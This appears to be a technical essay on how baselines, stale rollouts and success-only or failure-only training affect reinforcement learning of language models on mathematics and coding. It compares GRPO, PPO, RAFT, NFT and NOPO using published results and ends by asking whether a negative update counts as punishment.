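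*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) explains why the average reward works well as a baseline for the natural policy gradient. Suppose a learner chooses an arm worth 0.7 on 99% of trials and an arm worth 1 on the rest. Without a baseline, each draw of the first arm raises its probability with a weight of 0.7. The average reward is 0.703, and subtracting it changes the weight to −0.003. As a policy concentrates on one arm, the average reward approaches that arm's reward, so the updates from drawing it become smaller.

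A policy that concentrates on one arm too quickly may never try another. Suppose the chance of trying another arm is 1/2 on the first trial and halves each time the learner chooses the same arm. The learner then has a 29% chance of never trying another arm. If the chance instead falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on, the learner is certain to try another arm eventually. Mei and colleagues show that the natural policy gradient without a baseline concentrates exponentially fast, as in the first case. With the average reward as its baseline, it concentrates no faster than in the second. The variance is unbounded either way, so lower variance can't explain the difference.

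A learner that is certain to escape a suboptimal action may still take a long time to do so. In one simulation with 20 actions and noisy rewards, the learner began with an 88% probability on an action worth 0.95, while the best action was worth 0.97. It took about eight million steps to move to the best action.

This evidence applies only indirectly to PPO and GRPO, which don't divide the step by the probability of the action. For the ordinary gradient, Chung and colleagues prove that the learner in the two-armed problem eventually reaches the better arm, though in their experiments a negative baseline could keep it near the worse one for a long time. Mei and colleagues also use the true average reward, while a critic or a group of eight rollouts only estimates it.

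*BASIS* (2026) provides some direct evidence from language models. It reports that post-training Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems using REINFORCE with one rollout per prompt can collapse, with accuracy dropping considerably as training continues. A better estimate of the expected reward made training much more stable. The experiment doesn't show whether this stability came from lower variance or less committal updates.

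### Failures from an older version of the model

When the rollouts come from an older version of the model, the baseline changes even the average update. Developers often train this way, because generating and checking rollouts is slow and they want to use each one more than once. Arnal and colleagues analyse REINFORCE on such samples without any correction for their age. In their analysis, the average change in the logit of answer y is

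μ(y) × (reward of y − b) − (m − b) × π(y)

Here μ(y) is the older model's probability of the answer, π(y) is the current model's probability, m is the older model's average reward, and b is the baseline. If the two models are the same, b cancels and the formula reduces to the one with the implicit baseline.

Suppose the older model had the probabilities of the earlier example, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, but the current model gives A a probability of 0.98 and B and C 0.01 each. These are the average changes:

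| Samples and baseline | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, any baseline | +0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Old, baseline 0 | +0.004 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Old, baseline 0.2 | +0.16 | −0.10 | −0.06 |

Once B is unlikely, fresh samples rarely include it, so the model rarely gets an update for B. But half of the old samples are still B, and with a baseline of 0.2 each one pushes B down again, however unlikely B has become. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the same problem with rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline. The failures push the logits toward minus infinity, which eventually makes the model degenerate unless something limits this effect.

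Arnal and colleagues prove that the result depends on whether the baseline is below the older model's average reward. If it is, training on the old samples doesn't lower the expected reward, and the policy can keep a range of answers. Once the baseline reaches the average reward, the policy usually collapses onto a single answer. Suppose the older model had two correct answers with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05 and was wrong the rest of the time, for an average reward of 0.2. If training continues on those samples until the policy stops changing, the formula gives these final probabilities:

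| Baseline | First correct answer | Second correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.05 | 82% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 0% |

Arnal and colleagues argue that losing the second answer is harmful in a language model, even though all four policies are always right on this prompt, because the model needs a variety of approaches to handle problems it hasn't trained on. Losing options can also be harmful when the rewards are not simply pass or fail. In a bandit with 100 arms, the policy dropped to a single arm once the baseline reached the average reward of about 0.54, and further rounds of training couldn't recover the better arms it had lost.

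They then trained three small language models on mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per prompt and rewards of +1 and −1. They replaced the model that generated the rollouts with the current one only every 250 steps. With the group mean as the baseline, all seven runs of the eight-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 kept seven other runs stable.

The stable runs on old samples still penalised most failures instead of ignoring them. If one rollout in a group of eight succeeds, the mean reward is −0.75, so a failure has an advantage of −0.25 with the mean as the baseline and −0.15 with the lower baseline. In an all-fail group, the lower baseline gives every failure an advantage of +0.1, so the update makes those wrong answers slightly more likely. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) interprets the lower baseline as an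 extra term that makes the model imitate its older version's responses. The benefit may therefore come partly from keeping the model near its earlier behaviour.

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) reach a related conclusion in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*. They show that a broad class of updates on old samples leaves an optimal policy unchanged only if the developer either reweights the rollouts or penalises drift from a reference model and uses one particular baseline. The group mean of the penalised rewards provides that baseline. Reweighting scales each rollout by how much more or less likely the optimal policy is to produce it, but these weights become extremely variable for long rollouts. With fresh samples, any baseline would work. Cao and colleagues interpret subtracting a further constant as pessimism, meaning caution about answers that the old data barely cover.

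Evidence that the lower baseline improves accuracy is mixed. Arnal and colleagues found that it did better than GRPO on old samples, but they said more testing was needed. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared the two on seven mathematics benchmarks and measured an average accuracy of 48.4% for Arnal and colleagues' method and 46.4% for GRPO. GRPO was more accurate on three of the benchmarks, the competition problems AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25.

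With old samples, the contributions of a group's successes and failures to the loss may also no longer cancel. *ASymPO* (2026) points out that the advantages still sum to zero, but the current model may give the successes and failures very different probabilities. The resulting imbalance can make training unstable.

But old samples aren't harmful on their own. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) argues that REINFORCE on older samples takes a different path toward the optimal policy. Chung and colleagues recommend sampling from a different policy, one that tries every action often enough, and using weights to correct for the difference. In their bandits, this guaranteed convergence to the best arm with any bounded baseline. The risk that Arnal and colleagues identify arises when old samples are used with too high a baseline and without these weights.

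### Rare correct answers that a group misses

Even with fresh samples, an update can make a correct answer that isn't in the group less likely. Suppose a prompt has a common correct answer with probability 0.48, a rare correct one with probability 0.02, and two wrong ones with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. A group of eight contains the common correct answer four times and each wrong answer twice. If the algorithm subtracts the group mean and takes a step of size 1, the pass rate rises from 50% to 59%, but the probability of the rare correct answer falls from 2.00% to 1.86%. The baseline doesn't cause this drop, since without it the probability would fall slightly further, to 1.83%.

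On average over all possible groups, the rare answer's logit still rises, because a group that contains it pushes it up strongly. But most groups don't contain it. Plyusov and colleagues calculate how often GRPO makes an update while missing such an answer. With a pass rate of p, a probability of τ for the rare answer and N rollouts in the group, the chance is

(1 − τ)^N − (p − τ)^N − (1 − p)^N

The first term is the chance that the group misses the rare answer. The other two subtract the cases in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, because GRPO makes no update from those groups. In the example, the chance of an update that misses the rare answer is 48% for groups of two, 84% for groups of eight, 52% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 128. The chance is highest at intermediate sizes because very small groups often produce no update and very large ones usually include the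 rare answer.

Plyusov and colleagues looked for this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. They trained it on mathematics problems using different group sizes and measured how many test problems it solved on a single try and how many it solved at least once in 256 tries. The second measure roughly tests whether the model can still find unusual solutions.

| Group size | Solved on one try | Solved at least once in 256 tries |
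|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |

Accuracy on a single try rose steadily as group size increased. But the share of problems solved at least once fell to its lowest at groups of eight, well below the untrained model, and then partly recovered with larger groups. This fits the calculation, although Plyusov and colleagues say their theory can't predict where the low point is.

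Missing rare answers probably doesn't explain the whole decline. In another experiment, the models had to solve mazes that each had only one correct path, so a group had no rare alternative to miss. The share of mazes solved within many tries still declined during training. The models must therefore have lost the correct path on some mazes while improving on others.

### What remains of the second premise

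The second premise still holds for a single update whenever the failed rollout has a negative advantage, but it doesn't imply that the baseline makes wrong answers less likely than they would have been without it. With fresh samples and small steps, B's logit falls by an average of 0.10 with or without the baseline. Without a baseline, the whole drop comes from draws of A. With a baseline of 0.2, draws of A lower B's logit by 0.08, draws of B lower it by another 0.05, and draws of C raise it by 0.03.

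This weakens the contrast between GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning that the argument relies on. If a developer samples from the current model, trains on the successes and samples again, the average step on each prompt points in the same direction as GRPO's. Both methods make a wrong answer less likely because the model sometimes gives a better one. They differ in the size of the step on each prompt and in how much the step varies from one group to the next.

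The contrast is greater when the developer reuses old rollouts. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps imitating the stored successes, while a method with a high baseline also keeps lowering the probability of the stored failures, even after the model has almost stopped producing them. Here the negative updates change what the model learns on average, and they can make training collapse.

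## Training on successes only and training on failures only

A developer can find out what failed rollouts contribute by training one model only on its successes and another only on its failures. With rewards of 1 and 0, training on successes only amounts to REINFORCE with a baseline of 0, and training on failures only amounts to REINFORCE with a baseline of 1. In theory, the two methods have the same average update on fresh samples, because the pass rate and the failure rate add up to one, so making right answers more likely is the same goal as making wrong answers less likely. In practice, they produce noticeably different models.

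### How rejection-sampling fine-tuning works

Zelikman and colleagues' STaR (2022), Dong and colleagues' RAFT (2023) and Singh and colleagues' ReST-EM (2023) all train a language model repeatedly on its own correct answers. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes RAFT as three repeated steps. The model writes several answers to each prompt in a batch. A checker scores the answers, and the developer keeps only those with the highest reward. The model then trains on the kept answers by ordinary imitation, which raises the log-probability of every token in them, and the next round starts from the updated model. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, each round used 1,024 mathematics problems with four answers each, so a model with a 25% pass rate would imitate about 1,000 of its 4,096 answers.

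Unlike RAFT, STaR restarts training from the original pretrained model in each round, and the model writes only one answer per problem, always choosing the most likely next token. For difficult problems, STaR also puts the correct answer in the prompt and asks the model for reasoning that leads to it. RAFT doesn't do this, so a problem that the model never solves adds nothing to the training data.

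### The objective behind each method

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* works out which function of the pass rate each method increases when it updates on fresh samples. For rejection sampling, the function is the logarithm. Its gradient is

∇ log p = ∇p / p = Σ (π(y|x) / p) ∇log π(y|x)

where the sum runs over the correct answers. The ratio π(y|x)/p is the probability of answer y given that the model answered correctly. The right-hand side is therefore the average of ∇log π(y|x) over correct answers, and a developer who averages over the kept answers is estimating exactly this quantity.

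The result is exact if the developer samples until the model has produced a fixed number of correct answers. With a fixed group of N rollouts, the method skips the step when all N fail, which multiplies the average step by the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^N.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so with very large groups its average step is

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇ (2 arcsin √p)

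Both methods move in the direction that raises the pass rate on a prompt, but they multiply ∇p by different weights. REINFORCE always uses a weight of 1. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* also gives formulas for finite groups, which produce these weights:

| Pass rate | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of 8 | Rejection sampling, very large groups | Rejection sampling, groups of 8 |
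|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1 | 2.6 | 100 | 7.7 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 2.3 | 10 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 10.1 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO gives very hard and very easy prompts the same extra weight, while rejection sampling favours only the hard ones. On the logarithmic scale that rejection sampling uses, raising a pass rate from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising one from 50% to 100%. The second improvement counts about 19 times as much as the first on GRPO's arcsine scale, and 50 times as much on the plain scale that REINFORCE uses.

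Small groups reduce these differences. At a pass rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight contain no success, so rejection sampling gives the prompt a weight of 7.7 instead of 100, which is still three times its weight under GRPO.

The logarithm also appears only if the kept answers are averaged separately for each prompt. In Xiong and colleagues' version of RAFT, the kept answers from all prompts are pooled and their log-probabilities are summed. A prompt with four successes then counts four times as much as a prompt with one, and the average update follows the gradient of the pass rate itself, not its logarithm, as in REINFORCE. Two developers who both say they use rejection sampling may therefore weight hard prompts very differently.

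It isn't clear that any of these weightings is better than the others. A model that could learn every prompt perfectly would put all its probability on correct answers under any of the three objectives. The weights matter only because prompts share the model's parameters and training stops before the model reaches that point. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* finds no reason to prefer another function to the plain pass rate. It compares the choice to picking between two standard loss functions in classification, where the better one depends on the task.

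### What happens to the discarded failures

Failures discarded from training still lose probability because the kept answers gain it. Xu and Fang (2026) prove a simple version of this in *Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts*. Apart from an extra term that encourages varied outputs, one imitation step lowers the logit of each incorrect answer in proportion to that answer's probability, whether or not the model sampled it. The step also lowers the logit of any correct answer that the group did not sample, by the same rule.

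Developers often take several training steps on the same kept answers. In the earlier example, answer A is correct and answers B and C are wrong. If the model imitates A for three steps of size 1, the probability of B falls from 50% to 31%, then 19%, then 13%, even though B never appears in the training data. The downward push on B weakens as B becomes rarer, whereas the push on a stored failure with a fixed negative advantage does not.

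Reuse also moves the model toward the mix of correct answers in the kept set, whereas fresh samples follow the model's current mix. In the earlier example with a common and a rare correct answer, suppose the kept set contains four copies of the common answer and none of the rare one. One small step barely affects the rare answer, but many steps drive its probability toward zero. A success-only method can therefore lose correct answers just by training too long on one batch.

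Xiong and colleagues tested RAFT++, a version of RAFT that corrects for samples having come from an earlier version of the model. It weights each token in the kept samples by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that sampled it, and applies PPO's clipping. Accuracy improved over plain RAFT only when both were used. Weighting without clipping did worse than plain RAFT, perhaps because a few tokens with extreme weights could dominate an update.

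### Success-only training compared with GRPO and PPO

Xiong and colleagues trained two models on problems from Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. They then measured average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, using 16 answers per problem.

| Method | Learns directly from failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 23.6% | 14.0% |
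| RAFT | No | 49.9% | 26.3% |
| RAFT++ | No | 52.5% | 27.5% |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 52.9% | 23.4% |
| PPO | Yes | 51.8% | 27.0% |
| GRPO | Yes | 53.9% | 29.4% |

RAFT++ beat PPO on both models and came within two points of GRPO. On the Llama model, even plain RAFT beat REINFORCE by about three points. So most of the gain doesn't require learning directly from failures, and learning from them badly can be worse than ignoring them.

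RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 rounds, and GRPO overtook it. Its entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, also fell much faster than GRPO's. When Xiong and colleagues loosened the clipping to allow larger increases in probability, entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ did better late in training. This supports their explanation that success-only training slows because the model stops trying different approaches.

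They also investigated why REINFORCE did so much worse than GRPO on the Llama model. Their REINFORCE scored a wrong answer as −1 and subtracted no baseline, so every answer in an all-fail group got a negative update. Dropping these groups gave the largest improvement, while dropping all-success groups did little. Reinforce-Rej, which drops both kinds of group, reached a final performance comparable to GRPO's. It still penalised failures in groups that also contained a success. Dividing by the standard deviation added little.

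Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main benefit comes from discarding all-fail groups, but one of their results doesn't fit this well. Subtracting the group mean also reduces every update in an all-fail group to zero, yet when they added only mean subtraction, the reward didn't improve and the model drifted further from its starting point. All-fail groups seem to do harm when each failure scores −1, but removing them can't fully explain GRPO's benefit.

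Xu and Fang report a stronger result for success-only training. Their method, positive-only policy optimization (POPO), trains the model to imitate correct answers and gives more weight to those it was already likely to produce. It also penalises internal representations that move too far from those of a slowly updated copy of the model. They trained six models on about 40,000 mathematics problems and measured how many problems each model solved at least once in eight tries. Averaged over five benchmarks, POPO beat GRPO for all six, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. Two of the six, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, are not Qwen models.

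The most striking score, from training that started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was 36.67% on AIME 2025 against GRPO's 30.00%, a difference of two problems out of 30.

POPO's extra parts probably explain much of its lead over GRPO. On AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 37.3% with full POPO and 33.3% with GRPO. POPO's average fell to 32.9% when all correct answers had equal weight, and to 30.9% without the slowly updated anchor. A stabilised success-only method can therefore compete with GRPO, but GRPO didn't get the same stabilisers, so the experiment doesn't show that discarding failures helped.

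### Failure-only training

Zhu and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a competition-style mathematics dataset, with eight rollouts per problem. One version learned only from correct rollouts and another only from incorrect ones, which scored −1. They then sampled 256 answers to each test problem and estimated the share of problems each version would solve at least once in a given number of tries.

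| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries | AMC23, 1 try | AMC23, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% | 41.0% | 100.0% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 62.6% | 92.5% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 100.0% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% | 62.0% | 97.5% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 97.5% |

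The model trained only on failures improved almost as much on a single try as the models whose training included successes. It also kept the untrained model's ability to solve nearly every MATH problem within 256 tries. The success-only model lost some of that ability, and the untrained model outperformed it on MATH at four tries. The differences on the other two benchmarks are less certain, since AMC23 has only 40 problems, of which the success-only model failed to solve three in 256 tries.

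A second experiment used Qwen3-4B in a mode that skips its usual long reasoning. Failure-only training raised its single-try accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, about the same as GRPO's 93.9% and the 94.5% the model reaches with reasoning mode on. Success-only training didn't improve the model. The model clearly had the ability already, and penalising wrong answers was enough to bring it out.

Zhu and colleagues explain these results by following the probability at a single token. Rewarding a token takes probability from all the others, including other good ones. Penalising a token gives its probability to the others, and the most likely alternatives get the largest increase in their logits. Suppose a model is choosing the next token in a solution and takes one step of size 1 after the draw:

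| Next token | Before | After rewarding the common good token | After penalising the bad token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common good token | 40% | 63% | 59% |
| Rare good token | 10% | 7.8% | 10.8% |
| Bad token | 45% | 25% | 25% |
| Nonsense token | 5% | 4.1% | 5.2% |

Both updates lower the bad token's probability by the same amount, but the success-only update also lowers the rare good token's probability, while the failure-only update raises it. Over thousands of updates, this difference could explain why the success-only model solved fewer problems in 256 tries. It also fits Chung and colleagues' bandit experiments, where low baselines made a learner settle on one option early and high baselines kept it exploring.

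Penalties also do little damage to words the model gives a high probability. If a wrong answer contains an ordinary word with a probability of 99%, the penalty lowers that word's logit by only 0.01. Once the model stops making a mistake, that mistake produces no more updates.

However, a penalty doesn't always shift probability to a good alternative. If the model in the table samples the nonsense token instead, penalising it raises the bad token from 45% to 49% and lowers the rare good token from 10% to 7.7%, because most of the freed probability goes to tokens that are already likely. Failure-only training therefore depends on the starting model's likely alternatives being mostly good.

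Zhu and colleagues report that accuracy falls noticeably if failure-only training continues for hundreds of steps. *NGRPO* (2025) attributes such instability to a penalty that stays the same whatever the model's success rate. Zhu and colleagues avoided the decline by adding the successes back at a tenth of their usual weight. This mixture scored 76.6% on MATH with one try and 96.7% with 256. On AIME 2025, it solved 56.7% of problems within 256 tries, more than any of the other methods.

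### The same test on other starting models

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with three starting models, using DAPO, which learns from both successes and failures, as the reference. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on only successes or only failures raised the training reward, but by less than training on both. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, training on either kind alone made the model worse.

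The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, failed in a different way under each kind of training. With successes only, its reward dropped sharply and later recovered, because the model had learned to guess the answer without working through the problem. A lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound solution, so success-only training reinforces both. With failures only, the reward went up and down without lasting progress, and the model eventually produced garbled characters. Tang and colleagues attribute this to repeatedly moving probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones.

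Tang and colleagues did confirm the effect on variety, as entropy fell quickly with successes only and stayed high with failures only. The failure-only models also did better than the success-only models on validation problems, even where their training reward was lower. But on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, failure-only training merely matched DAPO in the share of problems solved within 32 tries, so Tang and colleagues doubt that Zhu and colleagues' result applies widely.

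Models trained only on successes also wrote shorter and shorter answers, while models trained only on failures wrote longer ones. Penalising failed attempts therefore didn't make these models stop writing sooner. But writing a longer solution to a mathematics problem isn't the same as persisting after rewards have stopped, and some of the extra text may have been useless.

Tang and colleagues then trained on both successes and failures and varied their weights. Halving the weight of failures had about the same effect as doubling the weight of successes, so the ratio between the two mattered more than their absolute size. Validation results were best when successes had half the weight of failures. Penalizing likely tokens raised entropy and penalizing unlikely tokens lowered it, which is consistent with the example of the nonsense token.

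### More selective ways to use failures

Negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT) shows how close imitation can come to GRPO once it includes failures. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Math Reasoning*, start from the fact that a model's answers are a mixture of its correct and incorrect ones:

π(y|x) = p × π⁺(y|x) + (1 − p) × π⁻(y|x)

π⁺ is the model's distribution over answers when it succeeds, and π⁻ is its distribution when it fails. In the example with answers A, B and C, π⁺ puts all its probability on A, while π⁻ gives B 62.5% and C 37.5%. A developer who knows the old model, its pass rate and π⁻ can calculate π⁺ by subtraction. So with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, learning from failures alone would give the same result as imitating successes alone.

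NFT trains the new model to imitate successes in the usual way. For failures, it defines a second model as (old model − p × new model) / (1 − p) and trains it to imitate the wrong answers. Making a wrong answer more likely under this second model requires making it less likely under the new one. With a suitable weight for each prompt, NFT's first step is identical to GRPO's. The methods differ only on later steps with the same samples, when GRPO cuts off an update that has gone too far and NFT reduces it gradually.

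Chen and colleagues report that NFT clearly beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning on Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and matched or beat GRPO and DAPO. They conclude that the gap between imitation and reinforcement learning comes mostly from discarding failures. This fits Xiong and colleagues' finding that RAFT++ ends up behind GRPO, though only slightly.

Failures are more useful for training when the checker can't reliably recognise a success. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, studied checks that can prove an answer wrong but not right. A program that fails a public test certainly has a bug, but one that passes may fail on other inputs. When Qwen3-4B wrote programs for the coding benchmark TACO, 64.5% of those that passed the public tests were still wrong. Training the model to imitate the passing programs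 would reinforce many of these errors.

Their method, negative-only policy optimization (NOPO), penalises only the answers that fail the check. Each penalty weakens once the answer has become less likely than it was under a reference model. NOPO also multiplies the penalty by the share of the group that passed, so all-fail groups have no effect. Xu and colleagues scale it this way because penalising an all-fail group would make its answers less likely without indicating which answers should become more likely. At the start of training, the scaling gives each failure a weight equal to the size of the advantage it would get from subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. NOPO is therefore close to that version of GRPO with the positive updates removed.

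They measured how often the models solved a problem within 16 tries, averaged over three coding benchmarks, one logic puzzle benchmark and one mathematics benchmark. For Qwen3-4B, the average was 46.9% before training, 48.9% after GRPO, 50.7% after Zhu and colleagues' mixture and 52.9% after NOPO. For Qwen3-8B, the averages were 44.9%, 48.3%, 48.8% and 52.1%, in the same order. On mathematics, where the model checked its own answers, GRPO did slightly better than NOPO with Qwen3-8B.

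An agent's failed rollout can contain dozens of useful steps. JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* describes a manual check of 20 failed attempts to fix software bugs, in which at most 24% of the steps went in the wrong direction. The researchers had a second language model label the harmful steps, then trained the agent to imitate the rest of each failed rollout, with the harmful steps still visible as context. The agent therefore learned from the recoveries in these rollouts without learning to make the mistakes that preceded them.

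They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on rollouts from a stronger model and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. These are the averages over seven runs:

| Training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Failed rollouts, complete | 27.7% |
| Successful and failed rollouts, complete | 28.5% |
| Failed rollouts without the harmful steps | 29.7% |
| Successful rollouts | 30.9% |
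| Successful rollouts, and failed ones without the harmful steps | 32.2% |

In this experiment, "failure-only" training meant imitating failed rollouts rather than learning to avoid them. The agent still improved by about 21 points, because the failures came from a stronger model and contained better work than the untrained agent could do. A model that imitated its own failures wouldn't have that advantage. But the result does show how much useful behaviour rejection sampling discards when it filters long rollouts only by outcome.

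### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement disappears when the results are compared on the same measure. Xiong and colleagues tested average accuracy and found RAFT++ close to GRPO. Zhu and colleagues' success-only model was also only about two points behind GRPO on MATH with one try, but about four points behind with 256 tries. Both groups saw entropy fall quickly. Success-only training appears to give good single answers but less variety, unless the developer adds something to preserve variety, as Xu and Fang did.

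The evidence on penalties depends more on how often the starting model succeeds. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already solved 63% of MATH problems on one try. If every problem were equally hard, it would fail all eight rollouts in about one group in 3,000. The Llama model in Xiong and colleagues' experiments averaged 14% on its benchmarks, and at that rate all four rollouts would fail in 55% of groups. These figures are rough because real problems vary in difficulty, but they may explain why a fixed penalty worked well for one model and badly for the other. NOPO and GRPO avoid the problem because they make no update when every rollout in a group fails.

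The success rate can't fully explain the results, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was a strong reasoner before Tang and colleagues trained it, and failure-only training still made it worse. Training time may also matter, since Zhu and colleagues also saw a decline after hundreds of steps, and the difficulty of the training problems may matter too. Too many things varied at once across the experiments to separate these causes.

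All the penalty-only experiments used Qwen models, most often on mathematics. Their results may not hold for other models, because a penalty can only move probability toward alternatives to which the model already assigns reasonable probability, and Qwen's mathematical models were trained on large amounts of mathematical text. The Llama results compare success-only training with methods that use both kinds of rollout, so they don't show whether a Llama model could learn from penalties alone. For agents, JetBrains Research tested only imitation of another model's work, which can't show whether penalising an agent's own failed rollouts works better than discarding them.

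## Whether a negative update counts as punishment

Zhu and colleagues call training on wrong answers "negative reinforcement". In psychology, that term means strengthening a response by removing something unpleasant, so an update that makes a response rarer looks more like punishment. Under the argument's third premise, anything that pushes a response down is punishment. That is too broad, because extinction and rewarding a different response also make a response rarer, and neither is punishment. The negative update on a failed rollout could still be punishment, depending on whether the word means a consequence that makes a response rarer, an aversive event or loss, or an outcome worse than expected.

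### Consequences that make a response rarer

Under the functional definition, a failed rollout in a GRPO group with at least one success is punished on that update, because its low reward directly reduces its probability. A failed rollout is not punished under rejection sampling, or under REINFORCE without a baseline if it scores 0.

Behaviour analysts judge whether something is a punisher by how often the response occurs afterwards. *Punishment in a Procedure for Rapidly Establishing Steady-State Behavior* describes a test in which two responses earn equal rewards and the experimenter attaches the suspected punisher to only one. If it works as a punisher, preference shifts to the other response.

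Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and an unreliable checker passes each one half the time. Under GRPO, most failures get a negative update, but the model's preference doesn't change on average because both answers fail equally often. Suppose the developer then scores the second answer's failures −1 and leaves the first answer's at 0. The second answer's average reward falls from 0.5 to 0, and REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO all shift the model toward the first answer. Rejection sampling discards a −1 just as it discards a 0, so the preference stays the same. An extra penalty for failure can therefore act as a punisher under the first three methods but not under rejection sampling.

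When a failed rollout simply earns a reward of zero, the effect of the negative updates depends on the comparison. They add nothing to the average fall in a wrong answer's probability relative to REINFORCE without a baseline. If the comparison is instead the same training with all the failures removed, they account for a fifth of the fall in the earlier example with one correct answer and two wrong ones.

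Experiments with shock show why the average matters. Marchant and colleagues describe a design in which one group of rats got shocks for pressing a lever, and another got the same number of shocks at the same times, whatever they did. The second group went on working for food or cocaine as before, even though some of their shocks happened to follow a press. A negative update that follows every answer equally often is similar, since it pushes down each answer in turn without favouring any.

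### Aversive events and losses

Solomon (1964) defined punishment as a noxious stimulus that a subject would reject if it could choose between the stimulus and nothing at all. The subject will also learn new ways to escape or avoid such a stimulus. Pass/fail training adds no stimulus of this kind. The developer calculates the reward after the rollout ends and uses it only in the update, so the score never appears in the model's context, and the next rollout starts from a fresh prompt.

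The developer doesn't take away anything the model already has, either. In *Response-cost punishment with pigeons* (Raiff, Bullock and Hackenberg, 2008), pigeons earned small lamps that served as tokens and later exchanged them for food. Losing tokens suppressed their responding. A language model doesn't carry a balance of rewards from one rollout to the next, so there is no balance for even a score of −1 to reduce.

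A weaker sense of loss fits better. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues count the absence of a palatable food as a possible punisher if it depends on what the animal did. An empty goal box isn't a punishment by their test, because the rat loses no food by running, but a wrong answer may be. In the three-answer example, the correct answer has probability 0.2 and wrong answer B has 0.5, so a model that couldn't give B would be right 40% of the time. The model loses that chance when it gives B. But it loses the same chance under rejection sampling, because the loss comes from the task and doesn't depend on the update.

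### Outcomes worse than expected

An outcome of zero can act as a punishment if a better outcome was likely. *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence in Instrumental and Pavlovian* makes this point about people who used rewards and punishments to learn which choices to make about mushrooms. Even if a person valued the punishments at zero, receiving one would still make the chosen action less likely, because zero is well below the average reward for a correct action.

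PPO and GRPO treat a reward of zero in much the same way. PPO's critic makes a prediction before the outcome, which is close to what psychologists mean by an expectation. GRPO's group mean is an expectation only in a looser sense, because it averages the rewards of rollouts generated from the same prompt at about the same time. Rejection sampling and REINFORCE without a baseline don't calculate an expectation.

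The table applies the three meanings to a failed rollout on a prompt that the model sometimes solves. The averages assume fresh samples.

| Method | This failure loses probability | Wrong answers as a group lose probability on average | Aversive event, or loss of something held | Reward below a calculated expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | No | Yes | No | No |
| REINFORCE, failures score 0 | No | Yes | No | No |
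| REINFORCE, failures score −1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GRPO | Yes, if its group has a success | Yes | No | Yes, if its group has a success |
| PPO | Yes, where the critic predicted too much | Yes | No | Yes, where the critic predicted too much |

Calling every shortfall a punishment would erase the distinction that Green and colleagues draw between omission and punishment. It would also weaken the argument, because a partially rewarded rat would then be punished each time it found the goal box empty and got less than it expected.

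### Whether punishment acts directly or through alternatives

Behaviour analysts disagree about how punishment makes a response rarer. In one account, direct suppression, a punisher cancels some of the reward for the response it follows. In the other, competitive suppression, the punisher makes the alternatives more attractive. If the second account is right, training methods that make wrong answers less likely only by strengthening right ones are more like punishment than they seem.

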